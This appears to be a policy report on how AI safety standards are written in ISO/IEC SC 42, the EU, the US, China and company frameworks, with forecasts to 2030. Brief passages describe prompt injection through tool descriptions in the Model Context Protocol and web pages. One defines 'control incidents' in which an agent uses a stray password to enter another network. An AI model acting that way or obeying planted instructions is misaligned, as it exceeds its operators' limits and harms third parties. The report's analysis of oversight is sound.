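Among the Chinese-led texts, officials make the largest claim for ISO/IEC 5259-4. It belongs to a series on data quality for machine learning and describes how an organisation should plan, collect, prepare, check and retire its data. SC 42 opened the ballot on the project in April 2020, approved the project that October and published the standard in 2024. China was one of several contributors to the series. A South Korean expert edited the part on governance, and experts from Japan and the United States edited two other parts.

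Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, told People's Daily that EU bodies had adopted 5259-4 and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with European rules. The adoption is plausible, since the European committees often adopt ISO and IEC texts, as they did with 23894, but neither SC 42's business plan nor SESEC, which the EU helps to fund, reports it. The claim about compliance is much stronger, because a European edition of an international standard gives companies no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act unless the Commission cites it for that purpose. Fan's institute also runs the Chinese committee, so it has an interest in these claims being believed.

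TS 8200, on controllability, has had less publicity but may matter more for safety. It deals with how a person or another system can take over control from an automated one. In April 2024, SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* defined the committee's planned guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, as an extension of TS 8200. The Japanese editor of ISO/IEC 42105 is therefore building on a Chinese-led text.

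### A generative AI guide that China will not adopt unchanged

TS 25568 is meant to help organisations deal with the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of training data. SC 42 added it to its programme between October 2024 and September 2025. It was still at an early stage in December 2025, and officials were calling it a proposal as late as November 2026. Xinhua reports that China developed it with several other countries but does not name them. The regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as such a proposal, because India was already leading an SC 42 study on guidance for generative AI applications in 2024.

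Alibaba Cloud employees contribute to the international text and drafted a proposal for a Chinese standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international framework, but one of them told a meeting in December 2025 that the international text's technical content was unlikely to suit China. The changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the international one, to gain an early lead at home.

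CESI's own expert, however, told People's Daily that Chinese developers could use the international guide directly for testing, content review and compliance. Both accounts can be true if companies follow the national standard in China and the international one abroad. In that case, China would be leading the drafting of a text mainly for other countries. Those countries could reasonably ask why they should adopt it unchanged when China has not.

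### Singapore's standard for benchmarking and red teaming

Singapore used the plenary it hosted in April 2026, the first in South-East Asia, to promote ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. The standard covers benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of prompts and score the answers, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the aim is to standardise both methods.

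Small differences in test method can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance of answering a dangerous prompt unsafely on each attempt. A laboratory that tries each prompt once will report a failure rate of about 3 per cent. One that tries each prompt five times, and counts a failure if any answer is unsafe, will report about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵) if the attempts are independent. A common method would let a buyer or regulator compare the two reports, though it would not make the model safer.

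*Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists 42119-8 as an approved work item for a technical specification, so most of the drafting and voting was still to come. The press release was premature in calling it a new international standard. Enterprise Singapore names countries that attended the plenary, including the United States and China, but not those that voted for the project.

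Singapore seems to have changed the committee's plans. In September 2025 SC 42's road map reserved the number 42119-8 for a text, more than five years away, on testing systems that continue to learn after release. Singapore also had working tools to build on. According to InDiplomacy (2026), its proposal draws on AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework, and on its tests for applications of large language models. MOSIP's developers did something similar with their scanner interface.

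### Objections to Indian, Korean and Chinese proposals

The published record rarely shows who opposes a proposal, but the resolutions from SC 42's October 2024 plenary in Versailles do. The objections in the table below come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Most of the proposals went to a ballot after the plenary, but the Korean report on data profiles did not need one. The last column uses the business plan's summary of new work a year later, which may be incomplete.

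| Proposal | Editor's country | Countries objecting | In the 2025 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | Britain, United States | Yes |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States | Yes |
| Removing identities from training data | India | United States | No |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, Britain, United States | No |
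| Template for recording ethical implications | South Korea | Britain, Germany | No |
| Overview of data profiles | South Korea | France | Yes |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Yes |

Britain and the United States each objected to four of the seven proposals, and only Japan's met no objection. Britain also opposed extra time for two projects with German and Canadian editors, which suggests that its objections came more from worry about the growing workload than from rivalry. The United States has worked with China, and the two nominated joint editors for the replacement of TS 4213. Objections did not decide the outcome, since India's proposal on output quality drew the most and still entered the programme.

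India also proposed work on verifying and validating AI systems, which went to a ballot in 2022 and became the third part of the testing series that Singapore later joined. The study of generative AI applications led to an approved project too. The Indian editors of both projects came from the local branches of ABB and Intel, so some of India's contribution depends on foreign companies.

India has had trouble keeping its experts involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* names ten people in the group on foundational standards. Four had confirmed that they were contributing, four had stopped responding and two had asked to leave. In the group on functional safety, India still needed to find active experts.

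South Korea proposed guidance on lightweight AI, meaning systems that run with little computing power. The proposal needed a second ballot, which SC 42 launched in April 2024 despite an American objection. By October the committee had set up the project but changed its scope to exclude efficient training, the subject of China's TS 42112. South Korean editors have also completed a specification on explaining AI decisions. It was published in September 2025, almost five years after the October 2020 decision to hold a ballot on it.

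### Editors, companies and benchmarks

Project editors have more influence over the wording of a standard than most convenors do. In October 2024 SC 42 renewed the appointments of 27 editors. Germany, Britain and Japan had four each, South Korea had three, China, India, Canada and the United States had two each, and four other countries had one each. The list includes only projects whose editors were up for renewal, but it suggests that South Korea does more editing than its modest publicity implies.

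The subjects of the texts a country leads matter as much as how many it leads. German editors edited the texts on impact assessment and on certifiers, and a British editor edited the one on logging what AI systems do. The group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 had a Canadian convenor from its creation until the end of 2024. A Japanese editor is working on guidance for auditors. None of the Chinese-led texts on SESEC's list sets requirements for certifying an organisation, although auditors could use the one on data quality when they examine a company's data.

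SC 42's resolutions list experts by country, not employer, so they do not show whether engineers from the companies with the strongest AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, take part. Chinese and Indian records do name some companies. Alibaba Cloud works on the generative AI guide, and the Indian list includes employees of Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, ABB, Intel and Samsung's Indian branch.

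Companies can also influence SC 42 through liaisons, which are outside organisations that contribute without voting. One is MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks and became a liaison after the Versailles meeting. In late 2025 it reported that two parts of the ISO/IEC testing series had reached the publication stage and referred to its benchmarks. A laboratory that follows those parts may therefore use tests that no national body wrote and that MLCommons can revise without an ISO ballot.

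## AI safety standards written outside ISO and IEC

The European Commission decided that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, to show that they meet part of the EU's AI Act, and European committees wrote a replacement. The US government publishes voluntary practices, China makes some of its standards a condition of selling a product, and the companies with the strongest models follow their own rules.

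### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that sorts job applications or decides on loans. Many of the requirements are general, such as the one that a high-risk system reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, the two European committees whose railway standards Japan struggled with. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching requirement. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that it meets the requirement.

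CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven Commission officials attend as observers, who explain the law but do not vote or draft. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national members vote and outsiders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote. Members must give the published text the status of a national standard. The Commission then checks, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests.

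The main texts correspond to articles of the Act, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe:

| Text | Subject | Articles of the Act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
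| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | 10 | In development |

### Why Europe replaced ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the Act in what they mean by risk and what the management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, managers decide how much of this risk to accept. Under the Act, the company must protect the applicants' rights whatever its objectives, and a regulator can overrule its managers. EN 18286 therefore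 ties each part of the management system to the law.

JTC 21 still uses ISO and IEC texts where they fit. Its supporting standards include international texts on logging and on evaluating language systems. Nannini and colleagues also list the second edition of ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring how well AI systems classify things. China leads the work on that edition, with an American joint editor. A Chinese-led text may therefore help companies comply with European law by giving them a way to measure accuracy, though the Act and the European standards would determine how much accuracy they need.

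### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025 as the new deadline, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The committees missed both dates, since they had published only one of the seven main texts, EN 18286, by then.

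In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October it let JTC 21 skip the formal vote on six delayed drafts if the enquiry went well. The committee will deal with any comments in the next edition, so the first edition could still contain mistakes pointed out during the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the shortcut exceptional and temporary.

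The EU's Council and Parliament also amended the law in May 2026, partly because the standards were missing. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The German enquiry on the risk management draft did not end until 11 November.

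The new dates may not leave enough time for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The Act does not define them, and the drafts cover them only as one kind of AI system. Nannini and colleagues point out that it matters where a system enforces its limits, because telling a model not to delete files is much weaker than running it on an account that cannot delete them. They conclude that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

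In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took just over three years from the first request, which was already faster than the four-year target but still too slow for the law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission would set clearer deadlines and accept interim texts as support for compliance. It would also clarify when it can issue "common specifications", its own substitute for a missing standard.

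The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of outside specifications under certain conditions. That could reduce CEN, CENELEC and ETSI's control over Europe's harmonised standards, which gave European railway manufacturers an advantage over Japan's. OpenForum Europe, which represents open-source interests, welcomes the change in Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). SMEUnited, an association of small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the plan could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

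### Who sits on the European committee

The public cannot find out which companies JTC 21's experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group also wanted the committee's minutes published and consultants to name their clients. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee.

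The Commission answered that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire that found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. Representatives of small firms and trade unions do lead some of the work, with Small Business Standards convening the group that wrote EN 18286 and ETUC leading a task group on inclusiveness.

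The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission says this applies only after it cites a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes earlier would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public may see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent. She cannot force it to comply, and the committee may have finished the main texts before the public can see the minutes.

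### The American centre and its voluntary practices

The US government's main body for testing AI is a small centre in NIST, the agency that also tests facial recognition. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Companies submit models to the centre by agreement.

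In October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An agent that finds a stray password while testing one server and uses it to enter another company's network would qualify. If an attacker had planted an instruction to do this in a web page the agent read, the agencies would not treat the agent as the primary cause.

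The practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. Companies should give each agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list, and assume that it will often find and exploit security flaws. They should be able to stop it quickly, rehearse for incidents, work with outside auditors, notify the government and share information publicly. Each company decides how to score an incident's severity, and the agencies leave a common scale to future work, so regulators cannot yet easily compare companies' records.

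Three agencies wrote these practices without the kind of ballot SC 42 holds, and no company has to follow them. NIST's guidance can still spread because people find it useful. The practices build on NIST's cybersecurity framework, which many companies already use.

The authority of America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on people trusting its results. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI, but outsiders could examine the method because the report was public. The centre has since stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August 2026 members of Congress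 began asking why.

The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. Even without political interference, the small budget and changes of director would limit what the centre could test.

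### China's cybersecurity committee

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, is the Chinese committee closest to the regulators on AI safety. It works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, and has published more than 400 standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariats of both TC260 and the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42.

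In September 2024 TC260 issued an AI safety framework, which it updated a year later. The second version covers risks ranging from false answers to models that help people make nuclear or biological weapons, and recommends measures such as kill switches and rolling a model back to an earlier version. The framework is voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator used these updates to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

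In March 2026 TC260 formed a working group on AI safety, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Siemens. The group's plans include two mandatory standards. One is for AI services that imitate human companions, and its leaders expect approval in April 2027. The other, on agents, would require human intervention in high-risk operations, records of the agent's actions and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that agent technology is immature and that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent".

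TC260 prepared China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, which took effect with a matching regulation in September 2025. The standard requires one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the service that produced the content. The height of the label text on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shorter side. The regulation requires online platforms to check the metadata and mark the content for their users. The EU's law also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but does not specify such details.

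Other standards become compulsory in practice because a regulator uses them to decide who may enter the market. In early 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. Companies had to use it for the safety assessment they submitted before offering certain chatbots to the public, although it was not a mandatory standard. The committee later turned it into a voluntary national standard. WAPI got into phones sold in China in much the same way.

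TC260 is doing something similar with home security cameras. The regulator has drafted a labelling scheme for internet-connected products, starting with cameras. A TC260 practice guide provides the basis for testing them, and the committee has proposed a national standard that builds on the guide and sets three levels of security. Foreign manufacturers could once ignore the guide, but it may now determine which label their cameras get.

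TC260 also has competition at home. At the end of 2024 the industry ministry created its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC01. A year later the committee had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 of its standards had passed review in its working groups. SESEC thinks it may compete with the committee that mirrors SC 42, which answers to a different agency. The rivalry extends to the ITU, where MIIT/TC01 took its test method for AI-controlled robots to the successor of the study group that had dropped China's facial recognition text. Six companies have completed the first round of tests. If several ministries promote their own standards, foreign companies may struggle to tell which ones will matter.

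### Company frameworks and agent protocols

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work roughly the same way. The company names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models for signs of them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on the model's answers, before going further.

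AI companies' safety frameworks are only partly a de facto standard. The companies copied the general approach from one another, but each chose its own thresholds and can rewrite them. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A buyer therefore cannot treat two companies' frameworks as the same specification.

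Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to build on the safety frameworks that companies invented, and officials can now inspect them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, also asks companies to write one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The code requires a company to say in its framework who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

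The protocols that connect AI agents to other software are much closer to de facto standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Connecting 10 AI applications to 20 services could take 200 connectors without a shared protocol, but takes only 30 implementations with one, because each application and each service implements it once. A service sends the application a list of its tools and describes each one. The model chooses a tool, and the application calls it and returns the result to the model.

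MCP was designed for convenience, and its safety rules are fairly weak. A malicious service can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but application makers decide whether to offer this. China's planned standard for agents would require human intervention in high-risk operations.

No national body voted on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies communicate. China is writing its own guides on how agents identify and contact one another, but developers elsewhere already have working protocols to build on.

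### Testing a model before release

The four approaches differ most clearly in what happens before a model or service reaches the public. The European rules have two rows because the Act treats finished high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

| | Who tests | Against what | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems | Usually the provider, an outside body in some cases | The Act, with harmonised standards as an optional route | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 |
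| EU: the most powerful general-purpose models | The provider, and outside evaluators in many cases under the code | The provider's framework and the code | Testing is compulsory, the code is voluntary |
| United States | The developer, and CAISSI by agreement | Tests that the developer and CAISSI choose | No federal law requires a pass |
| China: public generative AI services | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | TC260's security requirements | Certain services cannot open to the public without registering |
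| Company frameworks | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Its own thresholds | A promise, unless a law refers to it |

The developer does much of the testing in every row, so the choice of test matters. TC260's 2024 document is the most exact. It requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, with at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. To prevent excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

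Europe has no comparable pass mark, but a provider of biometric systems that fully applies the harmonised standards can assess its own system, while one that cannot needs an outside body. Providers will not be able to assess their own systems this way until the Commission cites the remaining standards. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Following the code gives a company a practical way to show compliance, but not the legal presumption that a cited standard would give.

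The tests also cover different risks. The American companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and models that escape control. TC260's questions cover 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that contradicts "core socialist values". A model could stay below every threshold in an American company's framework and still be refused registration in China because of its answers to political questions.

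## Who will shape AI safety standards, and whether they will converge

AI safety standards already differ where laws depend on them. The older cases from telecoms, biometrics and rail give some idea of whether the differences will last and who will write the standards. But AI differs from phones and trains in ways that weaken the comparison.

### Where the comparison is weak

Telecom companies fight over standards largely because of patents. A company can usually follow ISO/IEC 42001, or run a set of test questions, without using anyone's patented invention. Governments therefore have less reason to back a national variant for the royalties, and companies have less reason to pay engineers to sit on committees.

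Phones have to work on other people's networks, which is why operators dropped South Korea's WiBro once LTE had the larger scale. But a French AI risk assessment does not have to work with a Korean one, so two AI safety standards can coexist for decades, and the main burden is extra paperwork for companies that sell in both places. The failure of China's WAPI and TD-SCDMA abroad is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Agent protocols and content labels are exceptions, because one company's software has to read another's output.

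AI also changes faster. An ISO or IEC project has 36 months to reach its final ballot, and developers may replace a model several times in that period. A committee can define red teaming on that schedule, but it can't keep a list of attacks up to date. This favours companies, consortia and government testing institutes, which can revise a text in weeks. The faster pace may also shorten the time latecomers need to move from adopting standards to writing them, which was ten years or more in the older cases.

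WAPI lost votes because of its secrecy, but secrecy is sometimes justified in AI safety. Publishing test questions about making a pathogen could help people who want to make one, and developers could train a model to pass the test. A standard can avoid both problems by specifying the procedure, such as how many attempts testers make and which tools the model may use, while the testers keep the questions secret. Outsiders then have to trust the testers, which would be difficult between American and Chinese agencies.

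### The case for convergence

Most people who write in favour of convergence argue that it should happen, and some think it isn't happening yet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study for a research centre in Montreal, calls AI governance "increasingly fragmented and convoluted". It cites a data set of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and says that companies do not know which to follow. Its remedy includes deliberate overlap between countries' rules, which it calls regulatory interoperability. Several countries might, for instance, write the same standard into law. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and Google would save money if the remedy worked, though so would its smaller rivals.

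In *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) write that developers have to repeat assessments when they export a system that one country classes as low risk and another as high risk, and that this hurts small companies most. They propose a machine-readable label that reports a system's bias, energy use and data sources in a common format, while each country keeps its own limits.

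Companies could save a good deal if regulators accepted the same evidence for even part of their assessments. Suppose a company sells hospital software in five countries, each of which requires a $200,000 assessment, for a total of $1 million. If all five accepted the same evidence for 70 per cent of the work, the company would pay $200,000 once and $60,000 in each of the other four countries, or $440,000 in total. The regulators could still disagree about how many errors to allow.

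Wasi and colleagues offer two precedents for an AI standard. The first is ISO 27001, an information security standard that companies use to help them comply with EU data protection law. But it covers how a company manages security, and the researchers concede that an AI standard would also have to cover how a model behaves, which can change with a new prompt. The better precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It spread without a treaty because an American executive order and purchasing rules called for it, much as scanner makers followed the specifications of India's identity authority.

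Texts already shared across borders are stronger evidence of convergence than official pledges. Europe adopted SC 42's risk guide, ISO/IEC 23894, and China borrowed its process. ISO, the IEC and the ITU pledged to cooperate on AI standards at a summit in Seoul in December 2025, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. China's action plan of July 2025 calls for dialogue among national standards bodies and for work through the same three organisations, as ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports. Neither the pledge nor the plan obliges anyone to adopt anything.

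The vocabulary of AI safety has probably converged further than the official texts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends three steps for the most serious risks: testing for dangerous abilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their own frameworks on much the same steps. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the document, and the contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Nokia and the British Standards Institution. The document does not represent any government's position, but it suggests that Chinese and Western specialists would understand each other's drafts.

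### The case for fragmentation

*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that 2025 showed global AI governance was no longer the goal, and that the companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules will do best. It says the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are writing those rules. "Incompatible" is often too strong, since a company can usually obey two sets of rules by doing more work.

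The law is the best evidence for this view. A committee of engineers could not have reconciled ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act, because Europe's legislators had chosen a different definition of risk. Europe also will not test whether chatbots conform to China's "core socialist values".

Rivalry between the United States and China is the usual explanation for fragmentation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in 2026 that included a G7 summit with AI executives in France, a UN meeting of all 193 members in Geneva and China's preparations for its own conference in Shanghai. A China Daily commentary in January 2026 warned that export controls, limits on data flows and competing standards for "trustworthy AI" were dividing countries into blocs. It accepted that governments often have good reasons for such measures, because AI has military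 and intelligence uses.

These observers mostly cite summits, chips and trade, but the standards committees look calmer. At one SC 42 meeting, for example, the United States objected to more Indian proposals than Chinese ones. The US-China rivalry could still spread to the committees, as it did over WAPI.

Cooperation between Europe and the international bodies is also weaker in AI than it was in railways. CENELEC passed its RAMS standard to the IEC almost ready-made, whereas Europe wrote its main AI texts to fit its own law. CEN and CENELEC's freeze on AI proposals that the Commission did not request may exclude some new ISO/IEC texts. But People's Daily reports that China and the European committee hold talks on regulation, testing and methods for writing standards.

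People who expect AI safety standards to converge are largely describing definitions and procedures, while those who expect fragmentation are largely describing legal limits and rules on who may judge compliance.

### Forecasts to the end of 2030

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, based on a few precedents. "Six markets" means the United States, the EU, China, India, Japan and South Korea.

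| Kind of standard | Likely main authors | What would count as convergence by 31 December 2030 | Probability (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and management systems | SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 or its successor has more certificates than any rival in at least four of the six markets | 80% |
| Proof of compliance with law | JTC 21 and the European Commission; TC260 and China's internet regulator | At least two of the EU, the United States and China accept the same assessment as proof that a product meets their AI laws | 5% |
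| Tests of the most capable models | British and American government testers, the leading AI companies | Government testers in the United States, Britain and China publicly use the same written procedure for at least one dangerous ability | 15% |
| Agent protocols | AI companies, through the Linux Foundation | The same open protocol is the most common way to connect agents to tools in both the United States and China | 70% |
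| Content labels | TC260 in China, software and device companies elsewhere | One metadata format satisfies both the Chinese and the European rules | 25% |

The gaps between these numbers are a reason to negotiate one kind of standard at a time. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) similarly recommends an international framework for AI that proceeds domain by domain.

### Terms and management systems

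ISO/IEC 42001 is well ahead of competing standards, and a multinational company would rather show customers one certificate than several. A government can also recognise the standard without giving up control over how safe a product must be. EN 18286, the European replacement, applies to providers of high-risk systems, so a bank or law firm that only uses AI would still have reason to choose ISO/IEC 42001.

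Germany, Britain, Japan and Canada have supplied many of the editors and convenors for these texts, and that is unlikely to change much by 2030. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review in about 2028. The revision will start from the current wording, and a country that wants to change that wording needs experts in the working group by 2027.

China is the main risk to the forecast. The probability would fall to about 60 per cent if China required companies seeking public contracts to earn a good grade under its voluntary risk management standard, GB/T 46347, and one other large market did something similar with its own standard.

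### Proof of compliance with law

The EU and China each have the final say on what satisfies their laws, and the United States has little to offer in exchange for recognition because it has no compulsory federal test. Shared measurement methods may spread, but even if the EU and China counted errors the same way, they could still set different limits.

Judging by the railway cases, two regions of influence are the more likely result. China is already preparing its standards for use in countries without AI laws. According to People's Daily, officials are translating 78 Chinese national standards on AI into 12 languages, and the first batch of 15 included Khmer and Lao versions. These are separate from the 78 international standards that China says it has led. China has also started joint AI standards projects with Cambodia and Laos. The translations don't show that other countries have adopted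 the standards, and the newspaper names no foreign regulator that requires them.

European standards will probably also be used outside Europe. The author estimates a 40 per cent chance that at least one country outside CEN and CENELEC's membership will name a European AI standard in a law by the end of 2030.

If the Commission cited an ISO/IEC text on AI directly, it would show that European law can rely on a document that Chinese and American experts helped to write, and the probability of a shared assessment would rise to about 15 per cent. The proposed EU regulation on standardisation makes such a citation more conceivable because it would allow wider use of outside specifications. If the European standards are still missing in December 2027, when the duties for high-risk uses begin, the Commission may write its own specifications, which would probably draw less on ISO standards.

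### Tests of the most capable models

Few countries have their own AI testing procedures, so a procedure that works could spread quickly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most were better at setting up institutions than at testing or verification, and fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

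Bodies with access to the models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, will probably write the standards. The author estimates a 50 per cent chance that the two will publicly use a common written procedure for at least one dangerous ability by the end of 2030. The chance would be higher if CAISI had a bigger budget, kept its directors longer and published regularly.

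Adding China cuts the figure to 15 per cent. Chinese specialists want comparable results, and the World Internet Conference makes coordinated evaluation its first recommendation. But a test of hacking ability reveals something about the tester's own methods, and each government would suspect the other of holding back. According to People's Daily, China has also set up a working group with Russia to study how to evaluate large models. That work could lead to a separate method.

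An AI incident that harmed both countries, and that both had to investigate, would probably do more than any summit to bring about a common procedure, and could double the estimate. If Washington classified CAISI's methods, the estimate would fall to almost nothing.

### Agent protocols and content labels

AI most resembles telecoms in agent protocols. An agent that cannot reach other companies' tools is much less useful, so developers have a strong reason to choose the protocol that others already use. The standards that officials are having translated include China's guides on how agents identify and contact one another. These guides would test the rule that changes to a shared standard are adopted more widely than a rival standard. Chinese engineers would probably gain more from getting their identity rules into the open protocols than from promoting separate guides.

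Software can translate between protocols, so a split would do less damage than incompatible railway signalling systems do. A mandatory Chinese protocol would still lower the estimate from 70 to about 40 per cent. The safety rules are less likely to converge than the message formats, because China plans to require human intervention in risky operations and MCP does not require it.

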